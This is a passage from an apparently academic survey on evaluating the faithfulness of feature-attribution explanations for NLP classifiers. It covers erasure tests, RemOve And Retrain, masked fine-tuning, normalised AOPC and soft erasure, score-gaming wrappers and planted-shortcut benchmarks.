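Erasing words can also produce out-of-distribution inputs, which are unlike the sentences the classifier learned from. For example, deleting "movie" and "great" from "The movie is great" leaves "The is". The probability may then fall because the evidence is gone, or because the model behaves erratically on unfamiliar input.

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, showed how large the second effect can be for images. Their network classified 76.68% of the photographs in the ImageNet dataset correctly. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels with the average colour, its accuracy fell to 0.5%. But a new network trained on images altered in this way reached 63.53%. The remaining pixels still contained most of the useful information, so the first network failed mainly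 because it had not been trained on such images.

Comparing an attribution with a random ranking helps somewhat, because erasing words at random also produces unfamiliar inputs. But the comparison corrects for this unfamiliarity only if it depends on how many words are missing, not on which ones.

Hase and colleagues share the concern but disagree with Hooker and colleagues about what is wrong. They argue that a particular trained model clearly changed its prediction because parts of the input were replaced. A model trained on such inputs might have reacted differently, but it would be a different model. They object instead that the resulting explanations mislead people, who expect an explanation to reflect what the model learned from its data. When that data contained nothing like the text with words erased, the output depends heavily on other factors, such as the random starting values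 of the model's weights. Hase and colleagues call these explanations "socially misaligned", a term they take from Jacovi and Goldberg.

Their example is a BERT classifier that learns the sentiment of single words from a dictionary. If a test replaces a word with a mask token (a symbol that stands for a missing word), the input is always a lone mask token. The dictionary contains no mask tokens, so the classifier never learned what to output for one. Suppose two training runs both produce a classifier that gives "superb" a 0.95 probability of being positive, but one happens to give the mask token 0.50 and the other 0.90. The score for "superb" is the drop in probability when it is masked, so it is 0.45 for the first classifier and 0.05 for the second.

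Some erasure rules may produce texts that are less unfamiliar to the model than others. Hase and colleagues compared five rules by erasing a random 20%, 50% or 80% of tokens and measuring how much accuracy fell. They erased the same tokens under each rule, and attributed any difference in accuracy to how unfamiliar the resulting texts were. They used ten BERT models and ten models of its close relative RoBERTa on each of two datasets, SST-2 and SNLI. In SNLI, the model judges how two sentences are related.

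The two best rules were using a mask token and blocking the model's attention to the erased token. On SST-2, deletion lowered RoBERTa's accuracy by up to 4.72 points more than blocking attention did. Setting embeddings to zero, the rule that Jantsch and colleagues later used on Llama, lowered BERT's accuracy by up to 10.45 points more than using a mask token did.

Averaging over likely substitutes, as Marg does, was regularly more than 10 points worse than the best rule. This is surprising because Marg is the only one of the five rules that produces natural sentences. Accuracy may be a misleading measure here, since a substitute word can introduce evidence for the wrong answer and lower accuracy even if the sentence is ordinary input for the model.

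### Retraining on the erased data

Hooker and colleagues address this problem by training a new model on erased inputs, a method they call RemOve And Retrain (ROAR). The researcher computes attributions for every example in the training and test sets, erases the top-ranked 10% of each example, trains a new model from scratch, and measures its accuracy on the erased test set. The researcher then repeats the procedure with larger shares. If the attributions rank the important parts highest, the new model has less to learn from, and its accuracy should be lower than after random erasure.

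On three image datasets, Hooker and colleagues found that gradients, integrated gradients and a third basic method did no better than a random ranking. Only two methods clearly beat the random ranking, and both combine many noisy estimates. The experiments required 540 modified datasets and five training runs for each setting.

Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP*, adapted ROAR to text and fixed a problem with repeated evidence. Their example is "The movie is great. I really liked it." If the original classifier relied on "great", a faithful attribution ranks that word first. But once the test has erased it, the new classifier can learn to rely on "liked" instead. Accuracy stays high, so the faithful attribution appears to have failed. Their recursive version computes new attributions after each round of retraining. A faithful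 method should now rank "liked" highly, so the next round erases it too. Each round replaces another 10% of the tokens with mask tokens, which keeps the text the same length.

They summarise the results as a relative area between two curves, or RACU:

$$\text{RACU} = \frac{\int_0^1 [\,b(r) - p(r)\,]\,dr}{\int_0^1 [\,b(r) - b(1)\,]\,dr}.$$

Here $p(r)$ is the retrained model's performance after erasing a share $r$ of the tokens in ranked order, and $b(r)$ is its performance after erasing the same share at random. The numerator measures how much more erasing in ranked order lowers performance than erasing at random. The denominator is the area for a ranking that removes all the useful information immediately. In practice, the areas are approximated in steps of 10%. A RACU of zero or less therefore means the attribution is no better than random, and the intended maximum is 100%.

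No method was best in every test. With RoBERTa, integrated gradients had the highest RACU on SNLI and two sentiment datasets, but plain gradients had the highest on three artificial reading tasks. Scores also depended on the model, with integrated gradients scoring 56.7% on SNLI with RoBERTa and −13.9% with an older recurrent network.

Erasing words before retraining can also leak the correct label. Researchers usually compute these attributions for the correct label, so if "bad" is strong evidence for a negative label, the test will erase it from negative reviews but may leave it in positive ones. A new classifier can then learn that "bad" indicates a positive review, and its accuracy may rise. Madsen and colleagues argue that this can make a method look less faithful than it is, but never more. They also acknowledge that the procedure is impractical for slow methods such as SHAP, which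 would have to score the entire dataset, and difficult for large language models, which would have to be trained repeatedly.

### What retraining measures

Neither version of ROAR tests the original model. Madsen and colleagues state that their version evaluates a model architecture, not a particular trained model. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that they evaluate a different model, but argue that if accuracy drops, the erased inputs were very likely informative to the original model.

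Their own check of the method suggests a larger gap. They generated artificial data with 16 features, four of which contained information about the label, and ranked the twelve uninformative features first, the worst possible order. When they erased features in this order without retraining, a linear model's accuracy fell quickly. They considered this result false because it made a useless ranking look good. With retraining, accuracy did not fall until they began erasing the informative features.

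However, the formula for the data also adds a shared random disturbance to all 16 features, in different proportions, and this disturbance is about ten times as strong as the signal. A linear model trained on such data will normally use the twelve "uninformative" features to estimate the disturbance and subtract it from the other four. Because the model relies on those twelve features, its accuracy should fall when they are removed. A retrained model can do without them by combining the four informative features to cancel the disturbance. ROAR therefore correctly identifies which features are needed to predict the label, but misidentifies which ones the original model used.

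A simpler example, adapted from *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023), has two coin flips as the input and the result of the first as the label. Suppose a bad model relies on the second coin. A faithful attribution ranks that coin highest, but a model retrained without it can still predict the label perfectly from the first coin, so the attribution gets the worst possible ROAR score. An attribution that always ranks the first coin highest, without looking at the model, gets the best possible score.

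Song and colleagues found a related problem in real photographs when they blurred attribution maps with a fixed filter. Blurring cannot add information about the model, yet it improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons. The shape of the erased area seems to be the reason. On a dataset of bird photographs, a retrained model reached 71% accuracy when half of the pixels were erased at random, but only 28% when one random block of the same size was erased. Neighbouring pixels tend to be similar, so scattered gaps leave most of the picture recognisable. Song and colleagues tested only images, and it is unclear whether erasing an unbroken stretch of text has a similar advantage over erasing scattered words.

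### Training one model to accept erased text

Another solution is to train a model on both intact and erased texts from the start. Researchers can then use that model for its ordinary task and run erasure tests on it without retraining.

Hase and colleagues did this by adding a second copy of every text to the training data, with the same label but only a random 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of its tokens. This lowered accuracy on intact texts by an average of 0.7 points over six datasets. It raised accuracy on erased texts by up to 22.9 points and removed most of the differences between the four erasure rules they tried. (They left out substitutes, which would have taken too much computation.) This suggests that those differences came largely from unfamiliar inputs. But they measured accuracy after random erasure, so the choice of rule may still affect which attribution method wins.

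Training on erased texts changed which method did better in at least one case. Anchors searches for a set of words that nearly always produces the same prediction, whatever the other words are. On SNLI, it had better (lower) sufficiency than LIME for ordinary models, at 11.9 percentage points against 20.0. For models trained on erased texts, LIME was better, at 27.1 against 31.0. Comprehensiveness scores were mostly lower for these models. Hase and colleagues explain that words that push a model's confidence to an extreme are easier to find when the model has not been trained on erased texts.

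Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023), in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, developed a similar method and tested it on 16 datasets. During fine-tuning (the further training that adapts a language model to a task), they left half of the texts in each batch intact. For each of the others, they picked a random masking rate between 0% and 100% and masked that share of the tokens. RoBERTa lost no accuracy on intact texts, but it needed roughly twice as much training and sometimes failed to train reliably on two of the artificial tasks.

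They also checked whether the masked texts were still unfamiliar to the model by comparing its internal values on these texts with its values on randomly masked ones. The attribution determines which words are masked in the test, so the gaps are not random, and training on random gaps might not prepare a model for them. The texts passed this check consistently only after masked fine-tuning. A statistical test like this can detect unfamiliar inputs but cannot prove that there are none.

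Madsen and colleagues then masked the top-ranked 10% of tokens, recomputed the attributions, and repeated this until every token was masked. This follows recursive ROAR, but without the retraining. The table covers the methods that distinguish evidence for an answer from evidence against it. It gives the area between each method's performance curve and the random curve, in percent. Beam search looks directly for the masking order that gives the best test score. The second dataset, bAbI-2, contains artificial reading questions.

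| Method | SST-2 | bAbI-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | −3.7 | 19.7 |
| Integrated gradients | 31.8 | 40.3 |
| Leave-one-out, by masking | 51.6 | 40.2 |
| Beam search | 56.4 | 41.1 |

On SST-2, the two methods that mask tokens are far ahead. Madsen and colleagues say this is expected, because masked fine-tuning makes masked inputs familiar to the model and so makes these methods more faithful. But the result would also follow from Ju and colleagues' argument that a test can favour methods that resemble it, since this test masks tokens too. The experiment cannot distinguish the two explanations. On bAbI-2, the advantage almost disappears.

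Unlike ROAR, this approach tests the model that people use, as long as they use the specially trained one. It cannot test an existing model unchanged, because fine-tuning would alter it. It also relies on models that learned to handle mask tokens in their original training, as BERT and RoBERTa did, while most large language models learn to predict the next token instead. Madsen and colleagues suggest that it may be possible to tell such a model in the prompt that parts of the text have been redacted, but they did not test this.

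### Defining faithfulness relative to an intervention

Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, build the erasure rule into the definition of faithfulness. They define an attribution as faithful with respect to a particular model, a set of interventions (changes that someone might make to the input or to the model's internal values), and a tolerance $\xi$. It has to meet two conditions. The first is agreement, which means that the scores predict what each intervention does to the output:

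$$|\Delta \ell_y - \hat{\Delta} \ell_y| \le \xi.$$

Here $\ell_y$ is the model's raw score for output token $y$, before it becomes a probability. $\Delta \ell_y$ is the change the intervention causes, and $\hat{\Delta} \ell_y$ is the change the attribution predicts. The second condition is validity, which means the model's training must have covered this type of intervention.

Under this definition, the results of the SST-2 experiment don't contradict each other. Leave-one-out may best predict the effect of deleting words, and Marg may best predict the effect of replacing them. But an ordinary classifier learns only from intact sentences, so deletion and padding would both fail the validity condition. Replacing words with likely substitutes might pass, because the resulting sentences are close to normal.

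The paper comes from Guide Labs, which applied the idea to Steerling-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters. Steerling learns by restoring masked tokens, so partly masked texts are a normal part of its training. The masking test can therefore be run on the original model without retraining, but developers have to plan for it before they train the model. Guide Labs reports that Steerling's average benchmark performance is within about 10% of that of open models of similar size, which used roughly 2 to 16 times as much computing power. This comparison does not isolate the effect of masking on performance, because Steerling also differs from those models in other ways.

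For most existing large language models, mask tokens would fail the validity condition. Deletion is harder to judge. These models learn from enormous amounts of text, including some with typing errors and incomplete sentences, so a missing word may be less strange to them than to a BERT classifier. Hase and colleagues measured only BERT and RoBERTa.

Agreement can also be too easy. The Guide Labs paper defines a token's score as the change in the output when a mask replaces that token. If the only interventions are masking one token at a time, these scores are correct by definition, which is the circularity that Ju and colleagues criticised. Agreement is harder when the interventions include erasing several words together. In the toy example, leave-one-out scores of zero correctly predict the effect of erasing either "great" alone, but are wrong by 0.8 for erasing both. Shapley values of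 0.4 each correctly predict the effect of erasing both, but are wrong by 0.4 for erasing either one alone. If the predicted effect of erasing two words is the sum of their scores, the best compromise is about 0.27 for each "great", which is wrong by about 0.27 in all three cases. An attribution needs a separate score for the pair to do better.

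## Can erasure scores be compared across models and methods?

A higher comprehensiveness score on one model than on another does not necessarily mean the attributions are more faithful, even if the texts, erasure rule and cuts are the same. The model and the text limit how far the probability can fall. If a classifier gives "positive" a probability of 0.92 for a review and 0.90 for an empty text, even a perfect ranking may score close to zero.

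Carton, Rathore and Tan (2020), in *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales*, found this problem in a dataset of Wikipedia comments, some of which contain personal attacks. Annotators had marked the attacking words, so the rationale for a harmless comment was usually empty or very short. The classifier answered "no attack" by default, even for an empty text. An empty rationale for one harmless comment therefore seemed almost perfectly sufficient because it preserved nearly all of the model's confidence, although its comprehensiveness was 0.

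Their correction divides each fall in probability by the fall from the full text to an empty one, which they call the null difference. With $m(\varnothing)_j$ as the probability for the empty text, the corrected measures are

$$\text{comprehensiveness}_{\text{norm}} = \frac{m(x)_j - m(x \setminus r)_j}{m(x)_j - m(\varnothing)_j}, \qquad \text{sufficiency}_{\text{norm}} = 1 - \frac{m(x)_j - m(r)_j}{m(x)_j - m(\varnothing)_j}.$$

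Both scores run from 0 to 1 after clipping, and higher is better. With the correction, the rationales for harmless comments were barely more informative than an empty text. On FEVER, human rationales had seemed more comprehensive for refuted claims than for supported ones. The correction evened out the scores, so the difference came from the model's default answer. Similar differences between classes remained on Movie Reviews and MultiRC.

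### The highest and lowest attainable scores

The null difference accounts only for the full text and the empty one. *Normalized AOPC* (Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues, 2024) showed that scores also depend on how the model responds to the partial texts in between. Its version of AOPC erases the words one at a time until none are left and averages the falls, leaving out the empty cut. Comprehensiveness is measured by erasing the highest-ranked words first, and sufficiency by erasing the lowest-ranked words first, so that the top-ranked words stay longest. The highest attainable AOPC is therefore the best possible comprehensiveness score, and the lowest is the best possible sufficiency score.

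Two of their toy models show how much these limits can differ. Both read four words and output 1 for the full text and 0 for an empty one:

$$f_{\text{or}} = 0.7\,(x_1 \lor x_2) + 0.3\,(x_3 \lor x_4), \qquad f_{\text{and}} = 0.7\,(x_1 \land x_2) + 0.3\,(x_3 \land x_4).$$

The first model needs at least one word of each pair, and the second needs both words. The table gives the best and worst comprehensiveness rankings for each model.

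| Model | Order of erasure | Fall after each step | AOPC | Normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Or", best | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 0, 0.7, 0.7, 1 | 0.600 | 1 |
| "Or", worst | 1, 3, 4, 2 | 0, 0, 0.3, 1 | 0.325 | 0 |
| "And", best | 1, 3, 2, 4 | 0.7, 1, 1, 1 | 0.925 | 1 |
| "And", worst | 3, 4, 1, 2 | 0.3, 0.3, 1, 1 | 0.650 | 0 |

The worst ranking for the "and" model has a higher raw score than the best ranking for the "or" model. Carton and colleagues' correction doesn't help here, because the null difference is 1 for both models. Edin and colleagues instead rescale each score by its own limits:

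$$\text{NAOPC} = \frac{\text{AOPC} - \text{AOPC}_{\text{lowest}}}{\text{AOPC}_{\text{highest}} - \text{AOPC}_{\text{lowest}}}.$$

This reverses the order, giving 1 for the best ranking of the "or" model and 0 for the worst ranking of the "and" model. Scores can also differ between models that just add up a weight for each word. A correct ranking has a comprehensiveness of 0.75 when the weights are 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, but 0.90 when they are 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 and 0, only because the second model relies on fewer words.

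For short texts, researchers can find the limits by trying every order of erasure. But ten words have over 3.6 million orders, so longer texts require an approximation. Edin and colleagues use beam search, which builds up an order one word at a time. At each step, it extends the best partial orders with each remaining word in turn and keeps the $B$ best results. They run one search for the highest AOPC and another for the lowest. For a text of $N$ words, the two searches need on the order of $B N^2$ passes through the model. With BERT and $B = 5$, this took about a minute for a 100-word text. $B = 5$ was enough for most datasets, but the news articles in AG-News required $B = 1000$. Beam search can miss the true limits, so the researchers recommend doubling $B$ until the results stop changing.

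In an exhaustive search on short Yelp reviews, the highest possible AOPC averaged about 0.3 for one RoBERTa classifier and 0.8 for one BERT classifier. A raw score of 0.25 would be close to the best possible for the RoBERTa classifier but poor for the BERT classifier.

Edin and colleagues then compared raw and normalised rankings for twelve models and eight attribution methods. The table gives the Kendall correlation between the two rankings, where 1 means an identical order. Each cell gives comprehensiveness first and sufficiency second.

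| Dataset | Ranking of models | Ranking of attribution methods |
|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 0.87 / 0.47 | 0.97 / 0.97 |
| SST-2 | 0.89 / 0.43 | 0.90 / 0.92 |
| IMDb | 0.93 / 0.72 | 0.99 / 0.97 |
| SNLI | 0.71 / 1.00 | 0.81 / 0.86 |
| AG-News | 0.25 / 0.67 | 0.90 / 0.83 |

Normalising the scores changed the faithfulness ranking of models more than that of methods. Sufficiency on SNLI is an exception, where the order of the models stayed the same and the order of the methods changed slightly. The figures for models on SNLI and AG-News are less reliable because only three models were trained on each dataset.

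Normalising can't change which of two attributions scores higher for a single text and model, because it subtracts the same number from both scores and divides both by the same number. The order of methods can change only when researchers average over texts with different limits. Comparing raw scores is therefore fairly safe between methods on one model, but not between models. Edin and colleagues found eleven studies that had compared raw scores between models, including the one in which Hase and colleagues trained classifiers on erased texts. Those classifiers' lower comprehensiveness may partly reflect lower limits instead of worse attributions. The same applies to Tropeano and colleagues' comparison of language models before and after removing attention layers.

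Scores can still differ greatly between models after normalising. On Yelp, the best-performing method had a normalised comprehensiveness of 0.75 for a BERT classifier and 0.44 for a RoBERTa classifier, both trained on IMDb. Edin and colleagues suspect that the RoBERTa classifier fits the methods' simplifying assumptions less well, but did not test this.

### Soft erasure

Comparisons between attribution methods can also be unfair because of how the test uses their scores. ERASER's measures use only how each method ranks the words. If one method scores "like" at 0.9 and "movie" at 0.2, and another scores them at 0.6 and 0.5, a test that erases both words gives both methods the same result.

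Zhao and Aletras (2023), in *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics*, proposed soft erasure, which partly erases every word according to its score. Let $\mathbf{x}_i$ be the embedding of word $i$ and $a_i$ its attribution score, on a scale from 0 to 1. The test multiplies each number in the embedding by a random 0 or 1:

$$\mathbf{x}'_i = \mathbf{x}_i \odot \mathbf{e}_i, \qquad \mathbf{e}_i \sim \text{Bernoulli}(q_i).$$

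The probability $q_i$ of keeping a number is $a_i$ for sufficiency and $1 - a_i$ for comprehensiveness. If a word scores 0.8 and its embedding has 1,000 numbers, the sufficiency test keeps about 800 of them and the comprehensiveness test about 200. Researchers don't have to choose any cutoffs. Zhao and Aletras also hoped that inputs with partly erased words would differ less from the model's training data than inputs with missing words. They normalised the results with Carton and colleagues' correction and called the measures Soft-NS (sufficiency) and Soft-NC (comprehensiveness).

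They evaluated the measures by diagnosticity, introduced by Chan and colleagues, which is the share of cases in which a measure rates an attribution method's explanation as better than random attribution scores for the same text. With five attribution methods on four datasets, average diagnosticity rose from 0.394 to 0.529 for comprehensiveness and from 0.349 to 0.462 for sufficiency. Choosing at random would give 0.5, so comprehensiveness ended slightly above chance and sufficiency remained below it. Ties may explain part of the low figures, because the measures set negative values to zero.

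#### Equalising the amount of text

*Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, 2026) identifies a flaw in soft erasure. In the sufficiency test, soft erasure keeps a share of the text that, on average, equals the mean attribution score. If a method gives every word a higher score, the test keeps more of the text, so the model's output stays closer to the original. The comprehensiveness test then removes more of the text, so the output changes more. Both results improve even if the method is no better at identifying which words matter.

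Huang and Chan used a version of soft erasure for language models that randomly keeps or erases each word's entire embedding, using the attribution score as the probability. It measures the change in the probabilities of all possible next tokens instead of a single class. The table shows their results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on IMDb, where higher is better for both measures. DeepLIFT compares the network's internal values with those for a neutral input. Value Zeroing sets a word's internal vector to zero and measures the effect. Grad-ELLM, Huang and Chan's own method, combines gradients with attention.

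| Method | Words kept on average | Soft-NS | Soft-NC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 80 | 0.132 | 0.005 |
| Grad-ELLM | 62 | 0.138 | 0.013 |
| Gradient | 21 | 0.087 | 0.006 |
| DeepLIFT | 20 | 0.087 | 0.006 |
| Gradient times input | 19 | 0.086 | 0.006 |
| Integrated gradients | 18 | 0.089 | 0.005 |
| Attention | 17 | 0.052 | 0.004 |
| Value Zeroing | 8 | 0.032 | 0.004 |

The sufficiency scores closely follow the number of words kept, and random scores come second. To correct this, Huang and Chan raise every attribution score $s_i$ to a power $\alpha$, chosen so that every method keeps the same expected share $\pi$ of the text:

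$$\frac{1}{m} \sum_{i=1}^{m} s_i^{\alpha} = \pi.$$

Here $m$ is the number of words. Suppose method A scores three words at 0.64, 0.16 and 0.04, and method B scores them at 0.8, 0.4 and 0.2. The rankings are identical, but soft erasure keeps an average of 0.84 words for A and 1.4 for B. With $\alpha = 0.5$, A's scores become the same as B's, and so do its results. Huang and Chan repeat the test for values of $\pi$ from 0.05 to 0.95 and report the area under the resulting curve. They call the corrected measures π-Soft-NS and π-Soft-NC.

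After the correction, random scores had the worst sufficiency on IMDb with both Llama and Mistral. Attention and Value Zeroing, which had been the bottom two with Llama, were the top two with both models. Grad-ELLM, previously first, came third with one model and fifth with the other. No method had the best sufficiency on every dataset.

Grad-ELLM had the highest average comprehensiveness across five datasets with both models, but there are reasons to doubt its lead. With one model, the lead was only 0.520 to 0.517. With the other, it came entirely from BoolQ, where scores exceeded 1 because erasing part of the text changed the output more than erasing all of it. On the other four datasets, attention, Value Zeroing and DeepLIFT had higher averages. For each dataset and model, Huang and Chan also chose how many of the network's layers Grad-ELLM uses, based on the same measures they used to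 compare the methods, while most of the other methods ran with default settings.

Even when the amount of text was equalised, random scores had a higher average comprehensiveness than at least two real methods with each of the two models, and also with a Llama model of 70 billion parameters. Most methods did better than random scores only when $\pi$ was above about 0.5. It is unclear whether this is because the methods rank the most important words badly or because the models need more context to do the task at all.

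### Searching for the best-scoring explanation

Choosing the number of layers by the test score mildly optimises for the test. Beam search can optimise the score directly by looking for the erasure order with the highest AOPC, since that order is itself a ranking of the words. Edin and colleagues adapted their search from Zhou and Shah's *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics* (2022). Zhou and Shah asked why anyone should use a different ranking if comprehensiveness and sufficiency measure the quality of an explanation, since researchers could search for the explanation with the best score.

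Zhou and Shah did this for a RoBERTa classifier on film review sentences averaging 19 words. Their search maximised comprehensiveness minus sufficiency, averaged over every possible cut, with $B = 100$.

| Explanation | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 0.740 | 0.020 |
| LIME | 0.682 | 0.033 |
| SHAP | 0.612 | 0.034 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.525 | 0.044 |
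| Leave-one-out | 0.509 | 0.040 |
| Gradient | 0.327 | 0.108 |
| Random | 0.218 | 0.212 |

Beam search took 4.37 seconds per explanation, compared with 4.75 for LIME. Even with $B = 1$, it beat LIME in less than a tenth of the time. But unlike LIME, it only ranks the words and doesn't show how much more important one is than another.

The obvious objection is Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being useful once people optimise it. Zhou and Shah tested three versions of this objection. One was that the explanations might score well only on the measures they were optimised for, so they tried four others. With the beam-search explanations, it took the fewest erasures to change the classifier's decision, 25.2% of the words compared with 28.1% for LIME. They were competitive on two other measures, where leave-one-out was best because it optimises both by definition. Random explanations came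 first on the fourth, which Zhou and Shah regard as flawed. But all four measures also work by erasing words, so these results are weak evidence that the explanations are faithful in any wider sense.

The search might also exploit quirks in how the classifier handles particular partial sentences. If so, slightly changing the word rankings should ruin the scores. When Zhou and Shah added random noise to the rankings, the beam-search scores fell somewhat faster than the others but remained the best.

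Their third test used planted clues instead of erasure. They gave the texts random labels, added or replaced words to reveal those labels, and retrained the classifier, so they knew which words it had to rely on. When they added a single word, beam search, LIME and leave-one-out all ranked it first every time. When they added a whole sentence, but only to texts with one of the two labels, beam search placed 92% of the added words at the top, compared with 84% for LIME. When they added a sentence to texts with either label, beam search found 67% of the added words and LIME found 72%. SHAP did better than beam search when the clues were word replacements scattered through the text.

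Zhou and Shah conclude that their results largely dispel the worry about Goodhart's law, and they recommend the beam-search explanations. The first two tests support these conclusions, but the third gives little reason to prefer beam search to LIME. Beam search had its clearest advantage when erasing the added sentence turned a text into a typical example of the other class, which is also the kind of change that raises comprehensiveness scores.

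### Raising the score without improving the explanation

Zhou and Shah kept the model fixed and changed the explanations, whereas Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, kept the explanations fixed and changed the model. They put a BERT classifier inside a wrapper that changes the classifier's output only when the input is a partial text. A second BERT model learns to distinguish full texts, explanations on their own, and texts with the explanation removed, and to identify which label the explanation supports. The wrapper gives that label a probability of 1 when the input is an explanation on its own, and 0 when the input is a text with its explanation removed.

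Suppose the classifier gives "positive" a probability of 0.7 for "I like this movie. The acting is great." and 0.4 once the explanation is removed. Comprehensiveness is the difference, 0.3. The wrapper lowers the second probability to 0, which raises comprehensiveness to 0.7, the highest possible value for this text.

Hsia and colleagues used the top-ranked 10% of tokens as the explanation. On Movie Reviews, the classifier's performance on full texts stayed exactly the same, with an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of 92.4. Comprehensiveness changed as follows:

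| Method | Without the wrapper | With the wrapper |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.18 | 0.89 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.26 | 0.83 |
| LIME | 0.38 | 0.82 |
| Random | 0.01 | 0.65 |

With the wrapper, even randomly chosen words scored far higher than LIME did without it. Sufficiency improved by only 0.05 on average, because the original classifier's confidence already averaged 85.8% when it was given only the explanations.

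The explanations stay the same only if the researcher computes them with the original classifier. LIME also queries a model with partial texts, so it might return different attribution scores on the wrapped classifier. The new comprehensiveness scores describe the wrapped classifier correctly, since removing the explanation does lower its output. The experiment therefore doesn't undermine a comparison of attribution methods on one unaltered model, but it is a serious problem for a leaderboard that accepts different models together with their explanations. Edin and colleagues' normalisation would probably not expose the wrapper, because the inflated scores are already close to their upper limit.

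Training on erased texts doesn't solve the problem either. Hsia and colleagues examined EVAL-X, which tests explanations with a separate evaluator model trained on randomly masked texts. Explanations pass if the evaluator predicts the correct label from them almost as accurately as the original classifier does from the full text. The test is meant to catch explanations that merely encode the classifier's answer, for example by selecting a full stop for "positive" and a comma for "negative". But they selected the words in each review that were most typical of the predicted label in the training data, without examining how the classifier had reached its prediction. With ten such words, the evaluator was 83.7% accurate, close enough to the classifier's 92.5% to pass.

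Hsia and colleagues accept optimising a score within the rules, since benchmarks exist to encourage it. Researchers who tried to reduce errors on ImageNet had to make real advances in computer vision. Hsia and colleagues object that comprehensiveness and sufficiency scores can improve without any such advance. Zhou and Shah argue that anyone who accepts these measures as the standard of quality has no good reason to reject the explanation with the best score. Anyone who does reject it must believe that the measures leave something out.

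Zhou and Shah also point out that an attribution method can search for the attributions that score best on comprehensiveness, because calculating the score requires only the model and the text. An image classifier can't do this on a benchmark such as ImageNet because it doesn't have the correct labels during the test. An attribution method can't do it on Zhou and Shah's test with added words either, because it has no access to the list of words that the researchers planted.

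## Can attributions be checked against a known answer?

Researchers can know which words a model relies on if they plant those words themselves. They put an artificial clue into the training data, confirm that the trained model follows it, and check where each attribution method ranks it. Zhou and Shah used planted clues to test their beam-search explanations, and other researchers have built benchmarks this way. These benchmarks score a method by where it ranks the clue, not by erasing its top-ranked words, so a method gains nothing by imitating an erasure test.

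### Planting a shortcut

Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) created such a benchmark for text classifiers in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*. They had in mind developers who want to know whether a classifier has learned a shortcut, a simple rule that works on the training data but may fail elsewhere. For example, other researchers had found that BERT classifiers trained on film reviews largely ignore the rest of a review if it contains a rating such as "3 out of 10".

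The planted shortcuts use invented tokens, #0 and #1, that never occur in the original data. There are three types:

- Single token: #0 makes the label 0, and #1 makes it 1.
- Token in context: #0 and #1 have the same meaning, but only if a third special token is also in the text.
- Ordered pair: both tokens occur, and whichever comes first determines the label.

To make a synthetic example, Bastings and colleagues took a real text, inserted the tokens at random positions, and gave it the shortcut's label. These examples made each dataset 20% larger. For the two-token shortcuts, they also inserted single tokens into some of the original texts without changing the labels, so that one token alone did not predict the label.

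They then confirmed that the models relied on the shortcuts. Models trained on the mixed data labelled at least 99.7% of new synthetic texts correctly. Models trained only on the original data labelled 50% correctly, no better than guessing, so nothing else in these texts reveals the label. In a model that is right almost every time, the shortcut must therefore outweigh the rest of the text.

A method's precision is the share of the shortcut's tokens that it ranks in the top position for the single token, or in the top two for the other types. The table gives precision on IMDb film reviews for the single token, the token in context and the ordered pair, in that order. The LSTM is an older recurrent network.

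| Method | LSTM | BERT |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient, length of the vector | 1.00 / 0.50 / 0.52 | 0.99 / 0.87 / 0.96 |
| Gradient, mean of the vector | 0.25 / 0.27 / 0.20 | 0.41 / 0.38 / 0.41 |
| Gradient times input | 1.00 / 0.35 / 0.81 | 0.59 / 0.35 / 0.50 |
| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | 1.00 / 0.67 / 0.79 | 0.59 / 0.35 / 0.50 |
| Integrated gradients, special-token baseline | 1.00 / 0.71 / 0.81 | 0.99 / 0.64 / 0.61 |
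| LIME | 1.00 / 0.66 / 0.80 | 0.99 / 0.77 / 0.71 |

The best method depends on the model. With BERT, scoring tokens by the length of the gradient vector found nearly every planted token, on this dataset and two others. With the LSTM, it found only about half of them when the shortcut had two tokens, probably because it usually ranked one at the top and missed the other. Gradient times input worked much better with the LSTM than with BERT.

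Details within a method matter just as much. A gradient has one number for each dimension of a word's embedding, which the method must reduce to a single score. Taking the mean lets positive and negative numbers cancel out, which lowered precision with BERT from 0.99 to 0.41 on the single-token task. On the same task, the precision of integrated gradients rose from 0.59 to 0.99 when the baseline was BERT's mask token instead of a vector of zeros.

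Bastings and colleagues also measured how many of the top-ranked tokens a reader must check to find every token of the shortcut. For the token-in-context shortcut in IMDb reviews, the average was 2 when tokens were ranked by the length of BERT's gradient and 97 with LIME. A developer who looked only at the most strongly highlighted words in the LIME explanation would often miss half of the rule.

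These results conflict with the erasure tests. LIME did better than the gradient on most of ERASER's datasets and in Zhou and Shah's test, but here the gradient does better with BERT. The planted task may suit the gradient because finding the planted tokens doesn't require separating evidence for a label from evidence against it. The gradient score can't make that distinction, since it is the length of a vector and is never negative. Each result also comes from a single training run.

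### Making sure the model needs the clue

A planted clue is useful as a test only if the model depends on it. In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) argue that some earlier benchmarks relied on answers that might not be correct. For example, in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, Yang and Kim (2019) trained image classifiers for which they believed they knew the relative importance of the features. They expected an object that correlated with the label to receive a high score when the classifier's task was to recognise the background. But a classifier could reach the same accuracy from the background alone, in which case a low score for the object would be correct.

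Zhou and colleagues prevent this by reassigning the labels. They keep each original label with probability $r$ and flip it otherwise, then add a clue that matches the new labels. Without the clue, no model's expected accuracy can exceed $\max(r, 1-r)$. At $r = 0.5$, the original content is useless for predicting the new labels, so any model that does clearly better than chance must be using the clue.

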